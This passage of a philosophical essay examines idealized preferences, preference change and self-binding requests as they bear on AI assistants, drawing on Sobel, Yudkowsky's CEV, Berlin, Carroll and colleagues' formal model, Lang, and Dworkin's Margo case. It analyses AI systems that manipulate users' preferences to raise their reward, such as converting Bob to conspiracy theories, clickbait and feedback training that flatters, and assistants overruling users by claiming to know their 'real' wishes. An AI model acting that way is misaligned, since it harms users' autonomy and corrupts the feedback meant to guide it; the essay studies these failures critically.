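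Sobel's later paper gives a better reply. Visitors to a town ask local people with similar tastes where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse because the answer might create desires they don't have yet. If Alice would love butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, it suits her, even if she has never wanted any. Beaulieu's 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, also defends the informed self against Rosati, partly by counting a person's ideals about what kind of person to be among her existing motives.

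These replies work when new information bears on something the person already cares about. They are less convincing for the woman without empathy, who would need a different character as well as more facts. Rosati requires that a person's good connect with what she would care about in ordinary good conditions, when she is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Real people can sometimes meet these conditions, so an assistant can ask Alice what she wants after she has slept and has her test results in front of her, even though it can't consult an all-knowing version of her.

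### Why idealise at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch attacks the move from a person's actual desires to her ideal ones. Full-information theorists say that a person's desires make things good for her, and Enoch asks why, in that case, they need to improve her desires first. He compares this to putting a fresh battery in a watch, which makes sense because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a fresh battery couldn't make the reading more correct. If the theorists answer that her actual desires often pick the wrong things, they seem to be relying on some other standard of what is good for her.

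Sobel answers that the ideal conditions correct a person's picture of the options, and that there are facts about what the options are like whether or not anything is good. If a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart but imagines a man quite unlike the real one, she doesn't exactly want to marry *him*. Accurate information makes her desire a response to the actual marriage. Similarly, the organisers of a careful ice cream tasting clean people's palates between samples so that each flavour comes through properly, without deciding in advance which flavour should win. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

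Sobel's answer seems good, but it doesn't justify all of Harsanyi's conditions. It supports giving Alice a vivid sense of how the burger will taste tonight and how she will feel tomorrow. It doesn't obviously support making her calmer, more patient or more concerned about old age, because an impatient person can understand both meals. Anyone who counts only the patient Alice's wishes needs a further reason, and "patience is better for her" is the kind of answer Enoch predicted.

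### Preferences without errors

Behavioural economists use a similar idea to judge policies. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say that people often make choices they wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. On their view, a good policy helps people get what they would have chosen without these limits. Critics call this approach *preference purification* because it treats a person's choices as her real preferences mixed with errors that economists can filter out.

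*The Precarious Case of the True Preferences* (Špecián, 2019) examines two attempts to identify which choices reveal what people truly prefer. John Beshears and colleagues (2008) treat a choice as suspect if it is passive, complex, spread over time, made with little experience or influenced by marketing. Hunt Allcott and Sunstein (2015) would rely on choices that are informed, considered and active, and prefer long-run choices to impulsive ones. Špecián objects that few choices might pass a strict version of such tests, and that any threshold for enough experience would be arbitrary. We also can't always learn what a novice would want from what experts choose. A wine connoisseur ranks wines differently from a novice partly because they taste different to her. People who say they want to eat well in the long run may be saying what sounds respectable.

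Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, make a more basic objection. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front. An economist who wants to serve her real preference has to say which she would choose if she made no errors. But even if she knew everything about calories and had a perfect memory and unlimited powers of reasoning, the sight of the cake might still make her want it, and that isn't a mistake in logic. Infante and colleagues argue that economists can get a single answer only by imagining a rational agent inside her, with fixed preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that interferes with its choices. Economists assume this agent exists, with little support from psychology.

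In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends the idea behind purification without assuming an inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. For example, if Alice intends above all to protect her heart, believes that a daily burger will damage it and orders one anyway, we can see that her attitudes conflict without supposing that a wiser Alice is hidden inside her.

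However, there may be several ways to resolve such a conflict. Alice could give up the burgers or decide that her heart matters less to her than she thought, and consistency alone doesn't favour either. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff has argued that people with biases may have no settled preference for a policy to serve. Suppose a man says that an extra $200 a month would make up for a longer commute if the conversation began with a small figure, but $500 if it began with a large one. Removing the influence of the first figure might not reveal his true price, because he may never have had one, and an assistant that picked $350 on his behalf would be deciding for him.

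People sometimes confirm that they were making a mistake. Thaler describes hiding a bowl of cashews from dinner guests who were spoiling their appetites, and the guests were glad. Their reaction is good evidence that they had wanted to stop eating the nuts. A man who has eaten fatty food for thirty years and thinks his diet is fine has given no such sign. He may well be wrong about what it is doing to his arteries, and someone should tell him, but "he really wants to eat less fat" is at best a prediction about how he will respond to being told.

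### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of the ideal self designed for an AI is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky wanted a goal that people could safely give to a superintelligence. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Handing Fred box A does what he said but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B.

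For harder questions, the AI would have to work out, or "extrapolate", what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it to protect others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

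Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of what someone would want if he knew more. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. If Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, one sentence would change his mind, so the distance is short. At a long distance, he would not understand what his better-informed self wanted. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with a computer scientist who is curious about an abstract simulation, to show how much knowledge could change what someone wants.

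The full proposal is for humanity as a whole. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, and it would need more agreement to push people towards a particular future than to keep them out of one. If their wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky thought that people's volition should set a few general rules and not "optimize every detail of individual lives", so he didn't intend the proposal as a method for making everyday choices, such as what Alice should have for dinner.

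He also distanced himself from it almost at once. In the essay itself, he called it "already obsolete" because within two days he had decided that it confused a starting point for an AI with a description of a nice place to live. He added that he might scrap the idea in 2005. In a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that teaching an AI what people would want on extrapolation is far too complicated for a first attempt. This casts doubt on whether anyone can build it, but leaves open whether it would be a good goal.

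### The "real" self and the actual one

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described how such ideas can go wrong in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). People often say that their better self wants one thing and their passions another, which is harmless enough. But a ruler can then claim to know what the better self wants, perhaps because he speaks for reason, the nation or history. He can go on to conclude that the people he forces to obey are still free, because he is only giving them what they "really" chose. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what a person would choose if she were someone else as what she has actually chosen.

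Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good can sometimes be right, but he objected to pretending that it isn't coercion. An assistant that blocks Alice's order and admits to overruling her has to justify doing so. If it instead tells her that the real Alice wanted the salad, it seems to owe her no justification, and her protests become further evidence of how confused she is. The danger is greater with an AI than with the rulers Berlin had in mind, because the AI's account of her real wishes may rest on years of data that she can't inspect.

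The obvious check on a claim about what someone's better-informed self would want is to let the actual person reject it. Yudkowsky proposed this for people dealing with each other, arguing that they extrapolate badly and like to meddle. A friend shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and if Fred says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles it. Likewise, an assistant should tell Alice which fact or resolution it thinks she has overlooked. If she takes it in and still wants the burger, the assistant has to stop saying that she really wants something else. It might still have a case for interfering, but it would have to present it openly as paternalism.

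This check can fail if the assistant is persuasive enough, since it could keep arguing until Alice gives in and then count that as agreement. It should therefore state its reason once, in a form she could show to her sister or doctor, and treat her first clear answer as final. The check also can't help when there is no time to ask, as on Mill's bridge, though even then the assistant couldn't treat her silence as agreement.

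Yudkowsky himself did not extend the rule to very powerful AI. He imagines a genie that warns Fred that his wish is deadly. Fred tells it to stop its "insolent backtalk", and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and shooting Fred. He seems right that the genie should refuse, but it can refuse because it would be helping to kill Fred, without claiming that Fred, deep down, wanted to be refused.

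## Whose wishes count when preferences change

An assistant that reminds Alice of a resolution assumes that she still holds it. Suppose she told it in January that she had become a vegetarian, and in April she asks it to order a lamb curry. She may have misread the menu, or she may have decided after weeks of thought that eating meat is fine. Or the assistant may have changed her mind by spending all winter recommending restaurants known for their lamb. In each case, its records show the same stated preference followed by the same contradictory choice.

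If the order was a slip, the assistant should ignore it, and if Alice has reconsidered, it should update its view of what she wants. Influence is harder because it isn't always bad. A doctor who tells Alice she is anaemic also influences her, and she may reconsider her diet for good reasons. So the assistant needs to know both whether Alice was influenced and how.

### Noise and changes of mind

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often people's answers change when nobody is trying to change them. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children they supported, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that people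 wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Tossing a coin every time would give about 35% rather than 50%, because one answer nearly always comes up more often by chance. So on the hardest pairs, people's answers were closer to random than to perfectly consistent.

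Much of this looks like noise. Participants changed their answers most when their other choices suggested they saw the two patients as nearly equal, and a close call can go either way without any change in values. But when the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, the models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Noise alone would make them differ by about the same amount whatever the gap, so some people's way of deciding seems to have drifted.

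Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' details. They may have worked out what mattered to them or got tired of reading, and their answers don't show which. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second.

The participants made moral judgements about strangers, not choices about their own lives, so we can infer little from the percentages about how often Alice will change her mind about meat. But a changed answer is hard to interpret in her case too, and there an assistant may have caused the change.

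### When the AI causes the change

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a spiral in which people choose content that fits their interests, the content changes those interests, and the new interests guide the next choice. Other experiences can weaken the spiral, so it doesn't always escalate. The paper suggests the same may happen with AI assistants, because a user's next request partly depends on the assistant's last reply. If so, fifty orders for lamb are weaker evidence of what Alice wants than they seem, because the first few may have led to the rest.

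Some evidence suggests that AI can change what people want from AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that systems that seek a relationship with users can lead people to see AI as a friend rather than a tool, and to want more AI companionship in future. Developers usually collect users' preferences after a single interaction, which is when such systems are most appealing. A developer who makes an assistant friendlier because users liked friendliness could therefore end up with users who need it.

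*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that trying to influence users was among the AI behaviors respondents most disliked, and that many wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human". But an assistant can't avoid affecting people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how preferences form, including experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less. If Alice's assistant asks her to pick between two restaurants, she may like the one she picks better afterwards.

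### Present, past and future selves

Even if the assistant knew exactly why Alice had changed, it would still have to decide which of her wishes to serve. The simplest answer is that only her present wishes count. An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports this. Suppose that when Parfit was young he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. Now he is older and has no wish to write poems. It is hard to believe that he should write them anyway to satisfy his younger self.

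The simple answer works less well for the future. It implies that a 25-year-old who doesn't care about being old has no reason to save for a pension, even though she will care at 70. We could count her future wishes too, but then we have to explain why her past ones don't count, when they are just as much hers. Parfit raised this objection to the view that a rational person cares equally about every part of her life. He also doubted that anyone could judge a whole life from outside time, since we always judge from a particular moment.

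Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), considers someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer to be single, and if she stays single she will prefer to be married. He argues that she should consider how she would feel about each life while living it, and ignore how she would feel about a life she never leads. Roughly, if marriage would leave her mildly dissatisfied and single life would leave her miserable, she should marry. Carroll and colleagues point out that this approach relies on the judgement of future selves, which is risky if someone else is shaping them. An AI that could make a person love any life would easily pass Bykvist's test.

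Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise in which a person decides using a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. She might give more weight to selves closely connected to her present one, for instance through shared memories and values. Her self next year would then count almost as much as her present self, while a future self who had been brainwashed would hardly count.

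Many people think about their futures this way, but the answer depends on the weights. Carroll and colleagues worry that if someone resets her weights at every decision, she will keep starting plans that she later abandons. They also doubt that weights and wishes can be separated so neatly, because what Alice wants now may already include how much she cares about her older self. A further problem is that an assistant that sets the weights for Alice also settles the disagreement between her selves for her.

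### Choices that change the chooser

Sometimes a person can't know what she would value after a major change until she has gone through it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L.A. Paul imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say it's wonderful but you can't understand it as a human. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because it teaches parents something they couldn't have learned any other way and changes what they care about.

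People usually make big decisions by imagining each outcome and picking the one that seems best. Paul argues that this can't work for a choice like having a child, because you can't imagine beforehand what it will be like for you, and your values will have changed by the time you judge the result. She suggests that you can still choose rationally if you ask whether you want to discover what the new life is like, rather than whether you will enjoy it.

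One reply is that we can rely on other people's reports, as we do when choosing a foreign holiday. Pettigrew argues that someone can treat her future values like any other uncertain fact and use whatever evidence there is about them. Paul objects that she would then be basing one of the most personal decisions of her life on statistics about strangers. This seems a reason to use the statistics carefully, not to ignore them. But reports from people who have gone through the change have another weakness, because the change itself may have made them approve of it, as with the vampires who all recommend becoming one.

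An assistant has little basis for stopping someone from having a child, because neither of them knows what the experience will be like for her.

### Learning to like what you have

Preferences can also adjust to what is available. Jon Elster called preferences that do this *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. He was concerned with cases where this happens without the person intending it, not with someone who knows she can't afford to travel and deliberately takes up gardening.

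Adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who judges people's well-being by how satisfied they say they are. Amartya Sen discussed a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which far fewer widows than widowers described their health as poor, although widows were among the most deprived people there. If we go by such answers, the people who have been treated worst seem to need the least. Suppose a woman who has been told all her life that university isn't for people like her asks an assistant for jobs that need no degree. The assistant could make the same mistake by finding some and never mentioning that she could study.

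But the idea is easy to abuse, because almost anyone content with a life that others wouldn't want can be accused of having adapted. Healthy people might say this of the dialysis patients who reported fairly good moods. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that people who dismiss disabled people's satisfaction in this way often assume that disability is bad for a person, which is the point in dispute. Adjusting can also be sensible, as when a 40-year-old no longer wants to be a professional footballer. Donald Bruckner has defended acting on adaptive preferences that a person would endorse on reflection.

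So suspecting that someone has adapted her preferences to her circumstances seems a good reason to show her more options, but a poor reason to overrule her. If the assistant tells the woman about courses and grants and she still prefers to work, it has much less reason to call her choice sour grapes. It still can't rule that out, because one conversation may not undo a lifetime of low expectations.

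### An AI that changes how people judge it

Carroll and colleagues formally model what goes wrong when an AI can change the person judging it. The standard model of AI decision-making is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the AI observes the state of the world and takes an action, the world changes, and the AI receives a reward from a function that never changes.

Carroll and colleagues add a "cognitive state", *θ*, which includes anything that affects how a person judges the AI's actions, such as her wishes, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function. An action can change both the world and *θ*, so it can change the function that scores the next action. They assume that the AI knows all the reward functions and exactly how its actions change *θ*, so none of the problems below come from the AI's ignorance.

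In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one if he already is. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original self. Bob scores these actions as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI adds up Bob's scores, with each step scored by Bob as he is when the AI acts. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 10 + 10 = 20. Showing him conspiracy theories twice scores −100 + 100 = 0, because the original Bob scores the first step and the conspiracy theorist he becomes scores the second. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. So the AI will convert Bob whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 100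 and showing him conspiracy theories scores 800.

Original Bob would score three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 and three steps of nothing at 30. Bob the conspiracy theorist would score them at 300 and −300. No plan is best for both Bobs, so somebody has to decide whose scores count.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two selves and a change that can't be undone. If the new self can be sufficiently more satisfied on average than the old one could ever be, an AI that adds up scores in this way and plans far enough ahead will always make the change. The new self's satisfaction keeps adding to the total until it outweighs the old self's objection, which counts only once. Original Bob could try to prevent this by exaggerating his hatred of conspiracy theories, but the theorist could exaggerate too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

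Adding up scores from a person's different selves can produce a result that none of them wants. Suppose her original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer the AI to do nothing. An AI that maximizes the total will still influence her at every step but the last, because influence turns her into the changed self, who scores everything higher.

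Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the changed self here but with the original self in Bob's case, which involves conspiracy theories. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. To distinguish them, it would also need information about how the preferences changed or what they changed to.

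### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose judgement an AI should serve. Two more of their examples help explain the results. In one, adapted from Parfit's example of a poet, Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it won't make him happy. His AI could motivate him to do it, but he would hate it once he became a poet. In the other, clickbait attracts users at first but then leaves them disillusioned with everything the system recommends.

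| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the self that exists then | It converts Bob, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his first objection. |
| Final reward | The last self, for everything that happened | Earlier selves count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even over a single step. |
| Initial reward | The first self, for everything that happens | It can lock people into their first views, and it makes Derek a miserable poet. |
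| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people change for the better, and still pushes Derek into poetry. |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, but the AI may not alter how the person would have changed without it | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves the AI with nothing to do. |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | It serves clickbait, because it ignores the later disappointment. |
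| Privileged reward | One self chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose that self, and serving it can still turn the person into someone else. |
| ParetoUD | Every self the AI could bring about | It often permits only inaction. |

Some of these resemble methods already in use. Training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward. Training on human feedback can resemble final reward, since people rate an answer after reading all of it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

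Making an AI short-sighted is also harder than it sounds. A video site might choose one video at a time but pick whichever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under simplified conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system on the results eventually makes it behave like one that plans the whole session.

### Why unanimous approval permits so little

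The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. Carroll and colleagues call an AI's policy *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable self would score it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. ParetoUD picks a policy that passes this test and can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. The rule is attractive because each self compares the policy with inaction by its own standards, so nobody has to choose a correct self or compare one self's scores with another's.

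Only inaction passes for Bob. Each time the AI shows him conspiracy theories instead of doing nothing, original Bob's score drops from 10 to −100. A policy that does this even once is worse than inaction for original Bob, however much his conspiracy-theorist self would enjoy it. In general, every self has a veto, so if even one thinks inaction is strictly best, the AI must do nothing.

These vetoes belong to every self the AI *could* produce, including those it never will. Suppose Alice's assistant could help her learn Spanish, which she would love, but could also turn her into someone who despises foreign languages by lying to her carefully for months. That other Alice would rather the assistant did nothing, so under the rule it can't teach her Spanish. The better an AI is at manipulating people, the more selves it can produce and the more vetoes it faces, so an AI that is very good at this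 may be unable to offer even harmless help.

Inaction, by contrast, needs nobody's approval. Conspiracy-theorist Bob gives it −100 at every step, but it passes automatically because other options are compared against it. Diana's trainer has to leave her on the couch for the same reason. It also isn't always clear what counts as inaction. A news feed has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that treating ordinary news as "doing nothing" in the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary.

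Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in real situations, though it sometimes permits action. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor while stuck, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may talk Taylor into either career. The rule doesn't determine which, so the AI could choose at random, even though the same rule wouldn't allow it to nudge Diana off the couch.

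The rule resembles Bernheim and Rangel's, which also gives no verdict when a person's choices conflict. A less strict version would count only the selves a person actually has. L.A. Paul and Sunstein have suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges herself better off. Pettigrew replied that the nudge might have manipulated her into that judgement, and proposed that she should approve of the nudge both before and after it. The soothed Alice from the beginning meets Paul and Sunstein's condition but not Pettigrew's. Pettigrew's condition also excludes objections from selves who will never exist, so it allows Alice's Spanish lessons. It still rules out nudging Diana off the couch, since tired Diana objects. That may be the right result for an adult who has said she doesn't want to be bothered, unless she asked for the nudges beforehand.

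Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because, even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

### Old ideals or new ones

An assistant that helps someone live up to her ideals has to choose between the old ideals and the new ones when they change. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. The assistant can "drop anchor" and hold to the values she started with, but then it may hold her to ideals she has outgrown. Or it can "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she says she values now, but then it will accept every excuse.

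Lang imagines an assistant that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian asks the assistant whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The assistant mentions her ideal, and she replies that it isn't her ideal. Lang sees three possible explanations. The assistant may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her values, or she may be disowning values she still holds because they have become inconvenient.

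The first two are fairly easy to tell apart if she is honest and knows herself well, since she will say either that she never held the value or that she no longer does. The third is difficult because she will say the same things. Lang suggests looking for signs such as guilt, which points to weakness of will, or a feeling that the old ideal has become foreign to her, which points to real change. But he admits that guilt can mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he has absorbed the values of the people around him, but he is right to help.

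Lang proposes that the assistant and the user reason it out together. The assistant supports her considered values by default, asks what has changed and explains any doubts it has. The more sudden and unexplained the change, the more explanation the assistant expects before it revises its model of her. She only has to prove that the new values are now hers, not that they are good. The assistant can't veto her decision or force her to do anything.

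This is appealing for someone who has asked to have their views challenged, but it also favours people who are good at explaining themselves. Many real changes of mind are hard to put into words. Someone might stop being a vegetarian over several years without ever having an argument for it. Lang accepts that there may sometimes be no clear answer to why a person's values have changed, and in those cases would have the assistant wait before updating its model of the person. Waiting does little harm if the assistant only talks about dinner. If it also controls the shopping, a user who can't explain her change of mind well enough may keep receiving vegetarian food she no longer wants.

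Lang recognises that the conversation could change her values. If she thinks the assistant knows her better than she does, she may accept a false claim about what she values and then start living by it. He proposes that assistants by default influence people as little as they can, for example by keeping to plain text and stating facts in the least biasing way.

### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think we should govern how AI changes people's preferences, since it is bound to change them somehow. They distinguish four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and broad values. In their model, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being, as the AI estimates it, within limits on how it may change her.

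One limit concerns conflict between the layers. At each moment *t*, the model measures how far they recommend different actions, a quantity called *D*. Later conflict can count for less, through a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, and the total must stay below a threshold:

*D*₀ + *γD*₁ + *γ*²*D*₂ + … ≤ *ε*

Another limit is that the person, judging by the preferences she has at the end, shouldn't be too dissatisfied with what happened compared with the readily available alternatives.

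The soothed Alice would pass both tests, because she no longer worries about her health and ends up content. Judging by a person's last preferences has the same main weakness as final reward, and an AI can create harmony between someone's layers by removing whichever one conflicts with the others. So most of the protection has to come from Kanwal and Tran's other requirements, that people's values should rest on accurate beliefs and that influence should be limited to prevent manipulation. To apply these, developers would have to decide what counts as manipulation, the kind of judgement that Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule was designed to avoid.

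Kanwal and Tran present their model as a starting point. It separates what the AI does from how its designers have set up the interaction, such as the way it frames options or asks for feedback, and this distinction would be useful right away. If Alice drifted towards lamb because her assistant learned that she lingers over pictures of it, the company needs to change how it trains the assistant. If she drifted because the app always lists meat dishes first, the company needs to change the app.

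A company can check this more easily than it can find out whether Alice has reconsidered or just slipped, because it can record everything the assistant showed her. If the record shows that the assistant spent three months showing her lamb she never asked for, it can tell her so before placing the order and ask whether she still wants to be a vegetarian.

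## Advance requests that bind a later self

In January, Alice could also have told her assistant, "Don't order me any meat, even if I beg." A request like this is *self-binding*, meaning that it is meant to hold even if the person later objects. Alice is asking the assistant to follow her January instruction over any later order for meat.

The classic example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. Doctors and lawyers call this kind of arrangement a *Ulysses contract*. *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, a 1980 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling, opens with Homer's lines and discusses everyday failures of self-control, such as giving up smoking on New Year's Day and starting again in January.

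### Which self to side with

Two years later, in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) asked what other people owe someone like this. Suppose a man makes us promise to stop him from doing something, and when the time comes he releases us from the promise. It isn't obvious whether we must still stop him, or even whether we are allowed to.

Schelling distinguishes binding a later self from ordinary changes in what people want. A traveller who knows she will want to watch a late film usually books a hotel room with a television. Schelling would pay extra for a room where the television didn't work, because he knows he will want to watch the film and wants to stop himself in advance.

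Schelling's main example is Captain Ahab in an old film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has taken Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith comes to seal the wound with a red-hot iron. Ahab knows what will happen if nobody treats it, but he begs the men to stop, and three sailors hold him down. Schelling at first thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he began to doubt what his thanks would prove. He imagined recovering, thanking everyone, and hearing that his other leg was infected and needed the same treatment. He might then want to take back his thanks in case they encouraged the blacksmith. Schelling concluded that he was taking sides when he favoured the Ahab who wants to live, because he had no neutral way to weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life.

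This is another weakness of retrospective endorsement. The person who says thank you is the one whose pain is over.

American law, as Schelling described it, mostly refuses to enforce such requests. A weight-loss clinic can't hold a client who demands to leave, even if he signed up in order to be held. A promise to oneself has no legal force, because the person who made it can always waive it. Schelling wanted cautious experiments with changing this, but he worried that the "wrong" self might sign first, and that other people might demand vows that are voluntary only in name. He mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of prison if she agreed to be sterilised. With AI assistants, the pressure could be much milder and more common. If an insurer gave a discount to people whose assistants refused to buy cigarettes, a smoker who wanted to remain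 free to buy them would have to pay more for her insurance.

### What makes a case hard

Many cases are easy. If Alice asks a friend to stop her from emailing her boss when she is drunk, the friend can ignore her objections after she has had a bottle of wine. If she asks the friend to stop her from eating meat, then explains three months later, sober and well informed, that she no longer sees anything wrong with it, the friend should drop the matter. A case is hard when Alice later objects and is not clearly incapable of deciding, but the friend can't be confident that she has really changed her mind. A minor example is Alice asking for a burger at nine in the evening, when she is tired but coherent.

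Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a case where the later person is fully capable. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century is due to inherit vast estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to let him revoke the document.

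Parfit compares this with a promise never to give a friend cigarettes, even if she begs. Her begging doesn't cancel the promise, because addiction impairs her judgement. The Russian's judgement is unimpaired, and most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. So his wife is still bound only if the man now asking is not the man she promised, in the sense that matters. Parfit thinks she could reasonably see it that way. On his view, being the same person over time consists of connections such as memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker.

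Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that this argument also works against the young man. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, then the young socialist gave away somebody else's inheritance, and Parfit says that one self can't bind another by its promises. The wife has presumably changed too, so perhaps she is no longer the self who promised. The husband has also kept many of his memories and habits, so he should have some right to release her. Beck also suggests that if the young man has ceased to exist, she is his widow and no longer has the legal power to revoke anything.

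The first of these objections seems very strong. The more a later self differs from the earlier one, the less right the earlier one has to decide for it, so the idea of separate selves is a poor basis for self-binding. Some of the story's appeal may come from the peasants, who stand to lose the land. If the young man had instead made his wife promise to keep him from eating meat, few people would admire her for stopping him when he wanted some at fifty.

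### Margo

The best-known dispute about advance requests concerns Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel by jumping from page to page, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) imagined that years earlier, while fully competent, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. In his imagined case, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

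Margo can't make this decision. She doesn't remember her earlier one, so she isn't exactly objecting to it, but her obvious enjoyment of life counts against the document much as an objection would.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Ronald Dworkin (1986) had already noted that we can judge what is best for someone with dementia by considering her as she is now or by considering her whole life, and that the two approaches can give different answers. In the later book he distinguishes two kinds of interests. *Experiential interests* are interests in having pleasant experiences, such as painting or eating peanut butter sandwiches. *Critical interests* are interests in what the person judges to make her life good as a whole, such as raising children well or remaining independent. Antibiotics would serve Margo's experiential interests, but on his view they might harm her critical interests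 by giving her life an ending she thought degrading.

Dworkin also argues from autonomy, which he says lets people shape their lives according to their own character and values. He thinks this is why we let people make choices we are sure are bad for them. If we respected people's decisions only because they usually know what is good for them, we would have little reason to follow Margo's document, because she wrote it before she knew what dementia would be like. In his view, her decision still stands because she made it when she could shape her life in this way, and she no longer can. He concludes that her doctors should let her die, though he admits that this is troubling.

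Some philosophers would say that Margo has become a new person, in which case the woman who signed the document had no more authority over her than a stranger would. Dworkin holds that someone remains the same person through serious dementia. His argument depends on this, for the reason Beck gives in discussing the Russian.

Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard requests like Margo's when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Few people know much about living with dementia when they write such a request, and Margo, unlike a competent patient, can't change her mind if she turns out to have been wrong about her illness. Dresser also doubts that everyone has critical interests of the kind Dworkin describes, because many people take life as it comes rather than as a story that needs the right ending. But Margo does enjoy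 painting now, and she would lose that pleasure if doctors followed her request.

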